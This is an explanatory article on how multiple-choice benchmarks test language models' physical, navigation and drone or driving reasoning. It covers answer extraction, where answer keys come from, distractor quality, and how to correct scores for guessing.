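# Multiple-choice benchmarks for physical and embodied reasoning in language models: what they measure and where the format misleads

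## What a multiple-choice test of physical reasoning is

A multiple-choice test of physical reasoning is a set of questions about objects, places or machines, each with a short list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. Developers give these tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to estimate how well they handle motion, space and operating vehicles and robots. The question text is called the stem, the correct option is the key, and the wrong options are the distractors. A good distractor looks right to someone who misunderstands the problem. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of questions on which the model's choice matches the key.

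Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the multiple-choice format to a Kansas reading test of 1914, which its inventor offered as an efficient way to measure pupils' comprehension. The US Army adopted it on a large scale in 1917, and scoring machines later helped spread it to college admissions and driving-permit exams. Language researchers first borrowed questions from human exams, then wrote their own. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks in the field (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some questions and 18.5% used nothing else.

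### How evaluators read off an answer

Answer extraction is the step that turns a language model's output into one chosen option. It is needed because a model generates text instead of ticking a box as a student would. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Evaluators can therefore look for the answer in the text or in the probabilities.

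With the text method, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a letter. *Promptception* (2025) describes a typical two-stage version for models that take images. A pattern-matching rule first looks for a valid letter, and if it finds none, a second language model reads the reply and works out which option the first model chose. With the probability method, the model doesn't have to write anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition: for options a₁ to aₖ and a prompt x, the answer is the aᵢ with the largest log P(aᵢ | x), the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that option after reading the prompt.

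Evaluators cannot always compare option probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) could do so on open models and, in part, on GPT-4o, but the interfaces of Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models did not support it. Reasoning models are also harder to score this way because they write out long working before answering, so evaluators usually have to score the written answer instead.

Either method can misreport what a model would have answered. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five extraction rules on five reasoning models, using a general-knowledge test. The smallest of three Qwen3 models ranked first under a strict rule that accepted only phrases like "answer is X", but third under a looser rule that also accepted "X is the answer". If a rule can't extract an option from an output, that output is a parse failure, which Jo and colleagues,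 like most evaluators, counted as wrong.

The probability method has the opposite weakness, which is that it always returns an answer. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a model a quoted multiple-choice question and asked it to forecast how many readers out of a hundred would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, the model's most probable next token was a letter from A to D. It was about to answer the quoted question, but the scoring program still compared the probabilities of the five numbers. That prompt is more unusual than an ordinary exam question, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary exams, but any program that looks only at the permitted options cannot detect this kind of failure.

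### Models that see, models that move

Some questions about the physical world are text only. Others include a photograph or video and need a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input but still outputs text. VLMs usually consist of an image encoder, a large language model, and a small component connecting them, and are trained on huge collections of images paired with text (*VISOR*, 2026).

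A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs robot actions, and developers usually build one by extending a VLM. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines the term strictly, as a system that takes in images and instructions and generates the control commands itself. A model that only picks from a numbered list of ready-made robot skills does not qualify. Such a model is in effect answering multiple-choice questions, though its answers determine what a robot does.

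An open-loop test uses recorded or described situations, and the model's answer does not affect them. In a closed-loop task, each action changes what the model observes next, so errors and corrections carry forward. The terms are common in research on self-driving cars. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an open-loop test scores one planned path against a recording, while a closed-loop test makes the simulated car drive its plan step by step as the surroundings respond, and small deviations can build up into a failure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that an open-loop test scores a system in situations an expert driver encountered, while a closed-loop test uses situations that result from the system's own driving. Experts seldom go partly off the road, so recordings of them contain few chances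 for a system to show that it can recover.

Some tests are only partly open-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates the tested car's view as it moves but replays the other traffic from recordings, so the other cars never react to the tested car. An ordinary multiple-choice test is fully open-loop, because a model's answer to one question doesn't change the next.

### Physics, navigation and operations

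Questions about the physical world fall roughly into three groups. Physics questions are about what will happen, how far or how fast, such as where a ball lands after it rolls off a table or which way a stack of blocks will topple. Navigation questions are about where things are and which way to go. In a simple one, a robot faces north, turns right, drives three meters and turns right again, and the model must work out which way it now faces. In a harder one, the model is given a minute of drone video and must identify the route back to a building seen near the start. Operations questions are about which action or rule applies, such as whether a delivery drone with a low battery and a rising headwind should continue, return or land.

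These families overlap. Whether the delivery drone should turn back depends on how much energy the return leg takes (physics), how long that leg is (navigation) and what reserve the operator requires (operations). *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025), a set of 50,000 drone questions, has ten finer categories, from aerodynamics to regulatory compliance, including one for questions that mix the others. The families also differ in what makes an answer correct. A calculation settles most physics questions, whereas the answer to an operations question often depends on a rule or somebody's judgment.

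### A worked example: the braking drone

In an ordinary physics question, a drone flies at 15 m/s toward a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². What is the shortest distance in which it can stop? The options are 3 m, 22.5 m, 45 m and 75 m.

Braking at 5 m/s² takes 5 m/s off the drone's speed every second, so it needs three seconds to stop from 15 m/s. Its speed falls evenly, so it averages 7.5 m/s and travels 22.5 m in that time. For initial speed v and deceleration a, the distance is v²/(2a) = 225/10 = 22.5 m.

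Each distractor comes from a particular mistake. Forgetting the factor of two gives 45 m, which is also how far the drone would travel in three seconds without slowing down. The 3 m option is the stopping time with the wrong unit, and 75 m comes from multiplying the speed by the deceleration. A model that keeps choosing options like 45 m has a different fault from one whose errors are spread across the distractors, and a well-built set of questions lets a developer tell the two apart.

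All of this takes one formula and two numbers, and both numbers are in the stem. A drone in the air has to establish a good deal more for itself:

- That there is an obstacle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) sets out the constraint: the stopping distance has to be shorter than the distance at which the sensors are sure to detect an obstacle, and computing time eats into that distance as well. If the sensors are reliable only out to 20 m, a drone that needs 22.5 m may hit the wall with its arithmetic in perfect order.
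- The speed. What matters is the closing speed, which includes the obstacle's own motion. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, flew a small drone at up to 5 m/s past balls thrown at it and measured closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. Errors here are expensive because the speed enters the formula squared: a reading of 13.5 m/s in place of 15 shrinks the computed stopping distance from 22.5 m to about 18 m.
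- The braking limit. A multirotor drone brakes by tilting back, so its limit depends on how far it can safely tilt. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a planning tool based on German aviation guidance, works out the braking distance from the tilt angle, and by its formula 5 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 27 degrees. The limit may also be unusable in practice. In flight tests for *Robust and Efficient Depth-based Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Miniaturized UAVs* (2022), a person stepped out about 1.5 m in front of a miniature drone. It avoided the person at the lower speeds but not at 2.5 m/s, where it sometimes crashed because the hard braking itself made it unstable. By the textbook formula that stop needs only about 2.1 m/s².
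- The candidate answers. No list containing 22.5 m appears in front of a flying drone, and braking may not be the best response anyway. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone dodges sideways. It needs about 75 milliseconds from first detection to command and a third of a second to get clear, during which an object closing at 15 m/s covers some 6 m. That is an agile machine avoiding a ball, and a wall is wider, but a question about stopping distance leaves the option of swerving off the page altogether.
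- The moment to decide. The stem poses the problem at an instant of the test writer's choosing. A drone has to keep watching and pick that instant, late enough to be sure and early enough to act. For Mandaokar and Rinner the wait between first tracking an object and triggering the dodge (a median of 61 milliseconds) took far longer than processing a frame of radar data (about 14).

People who plan real flights treat the braking distance as one term in a longer sum. The *Glossary* of dipul, Germany's official drone platform, builds the safety margin around a planned flight area from the GPS error, the error in holding position, the map error, the reaction distance and the room for a maneuver such as halting, plus an optional extra. The platform's planning tool starts from realistic default values for inputs such as the pilot's reaction time, the maximum wind speed and the maximum pitch angle,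 but dipul's *Volume planner instructions* tell planners to check these values and adapt them to the actual drone and flight. If a pilot takes one second to react, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 15 m before it starts to brake.

The answer 22.5 m is decent evidence that a model can apply the braking formula to a problem someone else has set up, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a drone. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from tests. Construct validity depends on the claim as well as the score, so the same 90% can be good evidence that a model knows school mechanics and poor evidence that it is ready to fly a drone. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark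 papers they reviewed offered any evidence about construct validity.

### Why developers use the format

The people who build and run these tests know that answering a question about a physical task is different from performing it. Their first reason for using multiple choice is that it is easy to grade. A correct free-form answer can be worded in countless ways, and human experts are too slow and expensive to read every reply. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) criticize multiple choice in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, but they grant that grading it is fast, objective and easy to automate. Two laboratories that apply the same extraction rule and answer key to the same outputs will get the same score.

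The size of this advantage depends on the family of question. The answer to the braking problem is a number, which a program can check without answer options. The advantage is larger for operations questions, where a free answer might be a paragraph of sensible advice that two experts would grade differently. Even there, it has shrunk because models can now help grade free answers. Chandak and colleagues had models answer without options and used a second model to check each reply against a reference answer. On two hard tests of science and general knowledge, the checker agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another, and the method cost no more than multiple choice.

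Multiple-choice tests are still quick to run, so a developer can soon check whether a training run helped. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring an option by its probability takes a single pass through the model, while a written answer takes one pass for every token. That advantage disappears when a model reasons at length before answering, but the format remains much faster than simulation. Wang and colleagues write that a closed-loop driving evaluation takes hours per model and gives results that vary considerably between runs, while open-loop scoring is orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly reproducible.

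The best argument for multiple-choice questions may be that they help diagnose failures. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, imagine a robot told to find and wash a cup, whose gripper closes without securing it. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late, and the miss alone isn't enough to tell which. Questions can test these abilities separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend for any ability with several parts. Ferrag and colleagues' ten categories similarly let a developer see when a model does well on regulations but badly on energy.

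Balepur and colleagues object that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills, and that models good at the first are not reliably good at the second. Defenders of multiple-choice tests can reply that some tasks consist of picking. A model that ranks candidate flight plans, or checks another system's plan before takeoff, compares options it did not write.

The last argument for the format is that asking questions is easier and safer than running physical trials. Real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often a person to supervise and reset the scene, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a failure may break something or leave the robot in a situation where its original plan no longer works. A wrong answer on a test does no damage, so a developer can ask ten thousand questions, including ones about situations too dangerous to stage, and fly only the models that did well.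 This assumes that the questions test abilities needed for flight. The assumption is reasonable for a model that plans missions and explains its plans to an operator. It is less obvious for low-level control. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone avoided the ball in all 39 of its free outdoor trials using a radar tracker and a controller, with no language model on board.

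## Where the questions and the correct answers come from

The correct answer to the braking-drone question, 22.5 m, came from a formula, so anyone can recalculate it. Most published questions about vehicles and robots are harder to check because their answers come from a measurement of a real scene, a written rule, the question writer's judgment, or the output of another language model. A model's score measures how often it agrees with that source, so how meaningful the score is depends on the source.

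### Keys that an outsider can check

When the answer key is calculated from physics, a correct answer means that the model reached the result that follows from the question's assumptions, such as constant deceleration and no wind.

Measured answer keys come from records of real places. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known example, VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. The videos come from research collections in which people had already scanned the rooms in 3D and labeled the objects, so the position and size of each labeled object are recorded. For most questions, a program fills in a template from those records. In one template, the viewer stands beside one object and faces a second, and the model has to work out where a third is.

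Suppose a viewer stands at a stove, facing a sofa 3 m to the north, and a lamp is 2 m west and 1 m north of the stove. In metres east and north of the stove, the sofa is at f = (0, 3) and the lamp is at q = (−2, 1). The sign of f₁q₂ − f₂q₁ gives the side, and 0·1 − 3·(−2) = 6 is positive, which means left. The sign of f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ gives front or back, and 0·(−2) + 3·1 = 3 is positive, which means front. The correct answer is therefore "front-left", and the distractors are "front-right", "back-left" and "back-right". The same few lines of code can produce thousands of questions, and nobody has to judge the answers.

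Some parts of VSI-Bench work differently. People wrote the route-planning questions by hand, and questions about counts, sizes and distances take a number instead of an option, with more credit for closer estimates. For most of the set, though, a correct answer is one that agrees with the scan, and the scan can be wrong. If an annotator missed a chair, the recorded answer to "how many chairs" is one too low. Rooms are also predictable (beds are about as long as people), so a model may guess some answers without using the video, even if the scan is accurate.

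After measurements, written rules are the best source of correct answers. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) presents DriveQA, whose text questions come from the driving manuals of various US states. DriveQA also uses synthetic images, varied in perspective, weather and time of day, to test whether models can recognize traffic signs and judge who has the right of way. Models frequently struggle with right of way. Readers can check answers based on rules by looking up the rule, but those answers are correct only where the rule applies. For example, turning right on a red light is normally legal in most of the United States but normally illegal in New York City.

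### Keys from the person who wrote the question

People wrote the test questions before language models could write usable ones. For *PIQA*, an early question set on everyday physics, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to write a household goal and two proposed ways of reaching it, only one of which works. One goal is to lift an egg yolk out of a bowl with a plastic bottle. In the correct answer, the cook squeezes the bottle, puts its mouth to the yolk and lets go. In the wrong answer, the cook keeps pushing. People got about 95% of the questions right, and the best language model of the time got about 77%.

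Here an answer is correct if it agrees with the worker who wrote the pair. That is good enough for questions about eggs and bottles, since most readers share the worker's experience and anyone who doubts an answer can test it. The bigger worry was that people who invent wrong answers have habits that a model can learn. Bisk and colleagues therefore filtered out questions whose answers could be guessed from the wording. Later benchmark builders who used language models to write the questions and answers had the same problem, and they also lost the worker's physical experience with the objects.

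### When a language model writes both question and key

Ferrag and colleagues describe how they made UAVBench_MCQ, the set of 50,000 drone questions. A program picks a mission type, airspace, weather and drone type from prepared lists. A language model turns the combination into a scenario file, which contains the drone's mass and battery, the route, the wind, the no-fly zones and any faults. Validation software then checks that the required fields are there, the drone suits the mission, the route stays within its boundaries and drones keep their distance from each other.

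Next, a language model writes a description of up to ten sentences and uses it to write a question of at most 28 words in one of the ten styles. It also writes the options (typically four or seven, depending on the style), picks the correct one and gives a reason. At this stage the software checks that the fields are complete, the labels are in the right format and the options differ. If a question fails, the model gets up to three more tries.

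Ferrag and colleagues' design rules go beyond formatting. They require exactly one correct option, and distractors that are plausible but break at least one relevant constraint. These rules are sensible, but software that compares labels and looks for duplicate options can't tell whether a distractor really breaks a constraint, so the set relies on the model having followed that instruction. The style labels also rely on the model following instructions. The style is an input to the prompt, so "Hybrid Integrated Reasoning" on a question records what the model was asked to write, not whether the question needs such reasoning.

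The example that Ferrag and colleagues publish with the data carries exactly that label. A six-rotor drone is inspecting a harbor in fog. It is 420 seconds into the flight, the wind is 6.2 m/s, and a motor failure has cut thrust by 80%. Which action balances control, energy and obstacle avoidance? The options, slightly shortened, are:

- A: climb to 150 m for a clearer satellite signal and less fog
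- B: descend to 10 m to escape the wind and save power
- C: hold altitude and slow down to keep the camera steady
- D: turn around at once and head for base with a tailwind
- E: use maximum thrust to reach the target before the battery drops
- F: descend by autorotation, with the air spinning the unpowered rotors
- G: slow down, descend to 25 m and steer around the moving obstacles

The correct answer is G, the only option that mentions obstacles. Because the question requires obstacle avoidance, a reader who knows nothing about drones can get it right by matching words.

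However, a model that takes the stem literally and reasons about the physics will find the official answer, G, impossible. A multirotor drone can typically produce about twice the thrust it needs to hover. If it loses 80% of that, it has around 40% of what it needs, so it falls and can't hold altitude, climb or steer around anything. The scenario file lists a motor failure with a "severity" of 0.8, which became an 80% loss of thrust in the stem. If the failure applies to one motor out of six, the drone loses only about 13% of its thrust and G is reasonable.

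The other considerations aren't much better supported. According to the official reason, descending to 25 m avoids extreme gusts higher up, but the wind in the file is 7.1 m/s at 50 m, the highest point of the route, and by interpolation about 6.7 m/s at 25 m. Energy is hardly an issue either. By the paper's power formula, 420 seconds at full speed uses roughly 130 watt-hours, before any extra for maneuvering, and the battery holds 1,200. (A lithium-ion battery of that size would weigh close to 5 kg, nearly as much as the whole 5.2 kg drone.) In the description, a degrading battery also forces an emergency landing at a designated site, but the file lists no battery fault, and none of the seven options is to land at such a site.

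If the file's axes point east and north, as on a map, the route runs northeast with the wind behind it. The way home is then into the wind, which is why option D is wrong. But the description doesn't include the route's coordinates, so a model working from the description can't work this out.

The simulation is set to run for 1,200 steps of 0.02 seconds, or 24 seconds in total, so the motor failure scheduled for 420 seconds never happens. The validation procedure accepts this because it checks that a fault doesn't start before time zero and isn't too severe, but not that it starts before the simulation ends.

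One question out of 50,000 can't show how many others are like it, but the developers chose this one to represent the set, and it passed every automatic check. The repository also offers a "validated" set of about 2,000 questions, which is the better starting point for anyone using the data. For now, a model's accuracy on UAVBench_MCQ is best read as its rate of agreement with the language model that wrote the answer key. The two models will often agree because both are right, but they can also agree because both learned from similar text that cautious, multi-part answers tend to be correct.

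### Physics questions with model-made keys

Calculation ought to help here. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *AgentDrive*, describe a set of 100,000 driving questions called AgentDrive-MCQ, built in much the same way. A language model turns a structured driving scenario into a description of 10 to 12 sentences, and then writes five questions about it, one in each style:

- physics, with a calculation such as stopping distance or time to collision
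- policy, about traffic rules and defensive driving
- hybrid, which combines a calculation with a rule or safety margin
- scenario, about the main risk or priority in a situation
- comparative, about which of several maneuvers is safest

The notation for the physics questions includes speed, reaction time, the braking of the car in front and the minimum safe gap between the two cars. Here is an example of such a question, with made-up numbers. Two cars travel at 20 m/s. The one in front brakes at 8 m/s². The one behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². How big must the gap be? The rear car covers 20 × 1.5 = 30 m before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, for a total of 70 m. The front car covers 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the gap must be at least 45 m. A model that leaves out the reaction time gets 15 m, and one that leaves out the front car's braking distance gets 70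 m. A question like this does require the reasoning it is labelled as testing, and wrong answers like these could make excellent distractors.

In AgentDrive-MCQ, a language model does the calculations for the answer key. Ferrag and colleagues' algorithm requires physics and hybrid questions to have numbers in the stem and the options, but no step recalculates the answer. They also mention a cross-check stage for consistency and correctness, but don't explain how it works. The set might therefore still contain wrong keys, even though anyone with a calculator could find them. For questions in a standard form, twenty lines of code would be enough to check the keys.

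Hybrid questions can also have more than one defensible answer. Suppose the question about the two cars also mentions a two-second rule, which at 20 m/s means a gap of 40 m. The safe gap could then be 45 m, which satisfies both requirements, or 85 m, if the 40 m is added as a margin. Unless the stem specifies which convention applies, a model can do all the physics correctly and still be marked wrong for choosing the other one.

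For the comparative questions, the developers had a better source of answer keys available. They ran the AgentDrive scenarios in a driving simulator and labeled the results by rule, counting a run as unsafe if the car crashes, crosses on a red light or comes within half a second of a collision. In principle, one could simulate each of the four maneuvers in a question to see which is safest. Instead, the question-writing procedure starts from the scenario file, and the model chooses the correct answer. The simulator is simple and would make mistakes too, but they would at least differ from those of the models being tested.

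The models used to write questions included versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, and models from all four families were also tested. The results give only weak support to the suspicion that models do well on questions from their own family. ChatGPT 4o and GPT-5 Chat came first and joint second with 82.5% and 81.0%, but Qwen3 235B, which isn't listed as a question writer, also scored 81.0%, while DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored around 68%. A proper test would compare each model's accuracy on questions written by different models.

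### When the key is what another agent did

*PhysAI-Bench* (Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues, 2026) takes its correct answers from actions in a large collection of simulated drone missions developed from the UAVBench scenarios. Each mission is a dialogue in which an agent receives messages about its situation, calls software tools and talks to other drones. Wherever the agent took an action, the procedure can cut the record off just before it and turn that moment into a question. This yielded 10,178 decisions, about 71% of them on navigation and planning.

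A language model first summarizes the mission up to the cut and then proposes possible actions, both without seeing what the agent did next. The software then adds the agent's real action to the list, checks that it appears once and that no other option means the same thing, and shuffles the order. The real action ends up in each of the four positions almost equally often (between 24.8% and 25.3% of the time). Because the model proposes the other options without seeing the key, it can't give the key away by making it longer, safer or more complete than the rest. That can happen in a set like UAVBench_MCQ, where the writer has the key.

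However, a model that proposes sensible actions without seeing the key may well propose a better one than the agent took, and the software rejects only duplicates of the key. Ferrag and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded action is not necessarily the only valid decision or the best one.

The published example is a template, not a filled-in question, with four typical options, which are to fly to a point, hold position, ask another drone for help, or scan for possible collisions. In some situations, a careful pilot might do three of these within ten seconds. If the original agent scanned first and then held position, a model that would hold first and then scan gets no credit. The question does require a decision about what to do next, as labeled, but the score measures whether the model makes the same decision as the original agent.

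That agent wasn't always right, either. One good argument that Ferrag and colleagues make for testing single decisions is that a score for a whole mission can hide poor choices that the agent later corrected. But the procedure they describe selects every turn in which the agent acted and has no step for removing poor choices, so some of them could be marked as correct answers. The summary may also cause problems, because the agent had the full dialogue, while the model under test gets a summary by a writer who didn't know which detail would matter.

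Human checking reduces these risks for the 500 decisions used for the final scores and another 35 used for choosing settings. The comparison also excludes the models that wrote the questions. GPT-5.3 Chat scored highest on the 500, with 52%. Some unknown part of the other 48% consists of reasonable actions that the first agent happened not to take, so the model may have been wrong less often than the same score would mean with a calculated key. To estimate how large that part is, several experienced drone pilots could answer the same questions, showing how often they agree with the key and with each other.

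Overlapping teams made UAVBench, AgentDrive and PhysAI-Bench, so the three shouldn't count as independent evidence about the field. They do show the same researchers becoming more careful about how the answer options can reveal the correct answer.

### Where good wrong answers come from

The best model for distractors is the *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992), a test of about 30 questions on motion and force for students of introductory physics. Each question has five options, and the test requires almost no calculation. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car head-on, and students compare the forces the two vehicles exert on each other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students answer that the truck exerts the larger one.

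That answer came from earlier work in which students answered such questions in their own words and researchers turned the common mistakes into options. A student who picks the truck probably believes that heavier or more active things push harder, and a teacher can address that belief. The test became famous partly because students who could solve textbook problems still chose its wrong options.

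Model-written distractors usually lack this history. A model told to write something plausible but wrong produces its own idea of a mistake, and few people would make the one in the harbor question, using full thrust on a drone with a failed motor. *AutoDrive-QA* (2025) warns that a test with weak distractors may measure little more than skill at elimination. It converts three existing sets of open-ended driving questions into multiple choice, with distractors drawn from five categories of error: misconceptions about driving, faulty logic, misread sensor data, calculation slips, and ambiguity in the question. These categories are a clear improvement on "plausible but wrong", though the last is a strange choice, since an answer that follows from an ambiguous question may not be wrong.

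Categories of error are still not a record of errors that anyone has made. To follow the method of the *Force Concept Inventory* fully, a developer would let language models answer the questions freely, collect their frequent mistakes and use those as the wrong options. Students' misconceptions are not an adequate substitute, because a current model's training data contains the correct answer to the truck question many times, and the model may make physics mistakes that no student makes.

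A test can have very good distractors and still mislabel what its questions measure. In *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?*, Huffman and Heller (1995) analyzed which questions students tended to get right or wrong together. The questions didn't fall into the test's stated concept groups. The same analysis would be easy to run on the ten styles of UAVBench_MCQ, given answers from a few dozen models.

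### How common weak evidence is

Bean and colleagues' review suggests that drone and driving questions are not a special case. They collected benchmark papers from the leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts assessed them using the same list of questions. The questions covered what ability each benchmark is supposed to measure, how its authors define that ability, how they chose the tasks, how they score the answers, and what supports their conclusions.

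About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, though close to half of those definitions concerned concepts on which researchers disagree. Around 27% used at least some tasks because they were easy to get. Only 16% used statistical tests or similar methods to compare models. The experts read the papers but did not check the answers to individual questions, so these figures measure how well developers justify their benchmarks, and a badly justified benchmark may still have correct answers. Most of the benchmarks don't involve robots or vehicles, so the percentages don't apply directly to embodied reasoning. The most relevant recommendation does apply, which is that developers should define the ability and then show that the tasks require that ability and little else.

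### What reading the questions cannot show

A careful reader can find a wrong answer key, an ambiguous stem or a distractor that nobody would choose. Reading a random sample also gives a rough estimate of the share of faulty questions. If 10 out of 100 are faulty, the true share is probably between about 5% and 18%. Reading the questions takes little effort and, judging by the harbor question, more developers should do it before they publish.

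But a reader cannot see how a model arrives at its answer. Two models may get the same credit for choosing G, one because it accounted for the wind, the motor and the obstacles, and the other because the word "obstacles" appears in the stem and in only one option. A reader also can't reliably spot questions that are easier than they look. A question about the size of a table in a video seems to require the video, especially to someone who has just watched it, but most tables are about the same size, so a model may be able to guess. Finding out whether a model needs the video requires testing it on the same question without the video.

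## How guessing and unreadable answers change a score

A model that answers video questions without the video will still get some right by guessing. Its score, like an ordinary score, means little unless we know how many answers guessing alone would get right. On the four-option braking question, a model that picks a letter at random will choose the correct answer, 22.5 m, a quarter of the time.

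### What a guesser scores

The chance level is the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing. For a question with k options it is 1/k: 50% for two options, 25% for four and about 14% for seven. If a test mixes questions of different lengths, its chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions. *SAVU-BENCH* (2026), a test of how models combine sound and vision, has a spatial reasoning part with 66 two-option questions and 15 four-option ones. A guesser can expect 66/2 + 15/4 = 36.75 right answers out of 81, or 45.4%. (Averaging the number of options first and then inverting it gives 42.2%, which is wrong.)

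A model can often beat uniform guessing without understanding anything, by always giving the most frequent correct answer or option position. The accuracy of this strategy is called the constant-answer baseline. In *CausalSpatial* (2026), a test about collisions, blocked views and the paths of objects, 64.5% of the questions offer "Yes", "No" and "Not Sure", which was included to discourage forced answers. On these questions, uniform guessing gets 33% on average, but if "Not Sure" is never correct and "Yes" and "No" are equally common, a model that always says "Yes" gets 50%.

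PhysAI-Bench tests drone decisions and treats another agent's recorded actions as the correct answers. Always picking the same answer position scores at most 25.3%. Always picking the same kind of action could score much higher, because Ferrag and colleagues class 70.8% of the correct actions as navigation and planning. If every question offered exactly one action of that kind, a model that always picked it would score about 71%, well above the best model's 52%. The real figure is probably lower, since some questions will offer two or three such actions, but it would take only minutes to compute and is the baseline that matters here.

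### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and 1/k of the second, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k.

Solving for p gives

p = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The right-hand side is the chance-adjusted accuracy, which is 0 for accuracy at chance level and 1 for perfect accuracy. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions has a chance-adjusted accuracy of (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 60%. Under the formula's assumptions, it answered 60 of every 100 questions correctly without guessing and guessed correctly on 10 of the other 40.

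The adjustment is most useful for comparing tests whose chance levels differ. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* to put the multiple-choice questions of eight spatial tests on one scale, in an evaluation suite called EASI. They took the measure from *SITE* (2025), one of the eight, whose questions have varying numbers of options. For a test like this, the formula becomes (accuracy − r)/(1 − r), where r is the chance level of the whole test. GPT-5's raw scores on two of the tests, OmniSpatial and MindCube, were close, at 58.3% and 56.7%. The adjusted scores are further apart, at 44.4% and 35.4%, because a guesser gets about a quarter of the OmniSpatial questions right but nearly a third of the MindCube ones.

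Within a single test, adjusting for guessing can't change the order of the models, because the same chance rate r applies to all of them. It does widen the gaps between their scores, so a 3-point difference becomes 4 points on four-option questions and 6 points on two-option ones. Random error grows by the same factor, so the wider gap is no stronger evidence of a real difference.

Evaluators should also say which version of the formula they used. *MuseBench* (2026), a test about the arts, adjusts each question separately and then averages the results, whereas Cai and colleagues adjust the total. If a model gets all 15 of the four-option questions in the SAVU-BENCH mix right and half of the 66 two-option ones, adjusting the total gives 25.4%, and averaging over questions gives 18.5%. Neither method is wrong, but adjusting the total gives more weight to questions with more options, where a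 right answer is less likely to be luck.

### Models that half know the answer

The know-or-guess account leaves out partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the other two scores 50%. The formula converts that to 33% known, although the model has only narrowed down each question and doesn't know any of the answers. The difference matters for a drone, because a planner that is certain a third of the time, and can tell when, could ask for help with the rest, while one that can never decide between two actions could not fly unaided.

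Misconceptions make the guessing adjustment err in the other direction. A model that always forgets the factor of two in the braking formula picks 45 m. On a set of such questions it scores 0%, or −33% after adjustment, which is below the adjusted average of 0% for a model that knows nothing about deceleration and guesses at random.

There is some evidence that real models often have partial knowledge, rather than either knowing the answer or guessing at random. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, had GPT-5.4 answer 200 of its questions twice, once with the options and once in its own words. Another model graded the free answers. GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with the options and 45.0% without them, but a further 20% of its free answers were partly right, for example with the correct region but imprecise details. Giving half a mark for those raises the free-form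 score to about 55%, almost the same as the multiple-choice score. GPT-5.4 also gave a free answer that was at least partly correct to 37% of the questions it got wrong in multiple choice.

Changing the number of options is another way to test the adjustment for guessing. If models either knew the answer or guessed at random, the adjusted score would be the same however many options a question had. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports adjusted scores for versions with three, four and five options. With five options, every model fell to chance at counting objects made up of visible and hidden blocks. With fewer options, the Qwen model improved at counting even after the adjustment. Removing an option evidently did more than make guessing easier, perhaps because it eliminated a tempting wrong number. Chance-adjusted accuracy is therefore a sensible scale, with zero marking chance performance, but not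 a literal measure of the share of answers a model knows.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Exams for people have dealt with guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer to a k-option question loses 1/(k − 1) of a point and a blank loses nothing, a blind guess earns 1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0 points on average. The SAT, a US college admissions exam, used this rule until 2016, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. The aim was to keep students who guessed at random from gaining an advantage over those who left blanks.

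Deducting a quarter point for each wrong answer only partly removes the advantage of guessing. A student who can rule out one of the five options gains a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing among the other four instead of leaving the question blank. The penalty therefore rewards students for knowing when to guess, which a physics exam isn't meant to test.

Evaluators rarely penalize language models for wrong answers, mainly because models rarely leave a question blank. In their standard instructions, Cai and colleagues told models to pick the most plausible option when uncertain and never to refuse. If a model answers every question, its penalized score is accuracy − (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. This equals the chance-adjusted accuracy, so the penalty adds no information beyond that adjustment.

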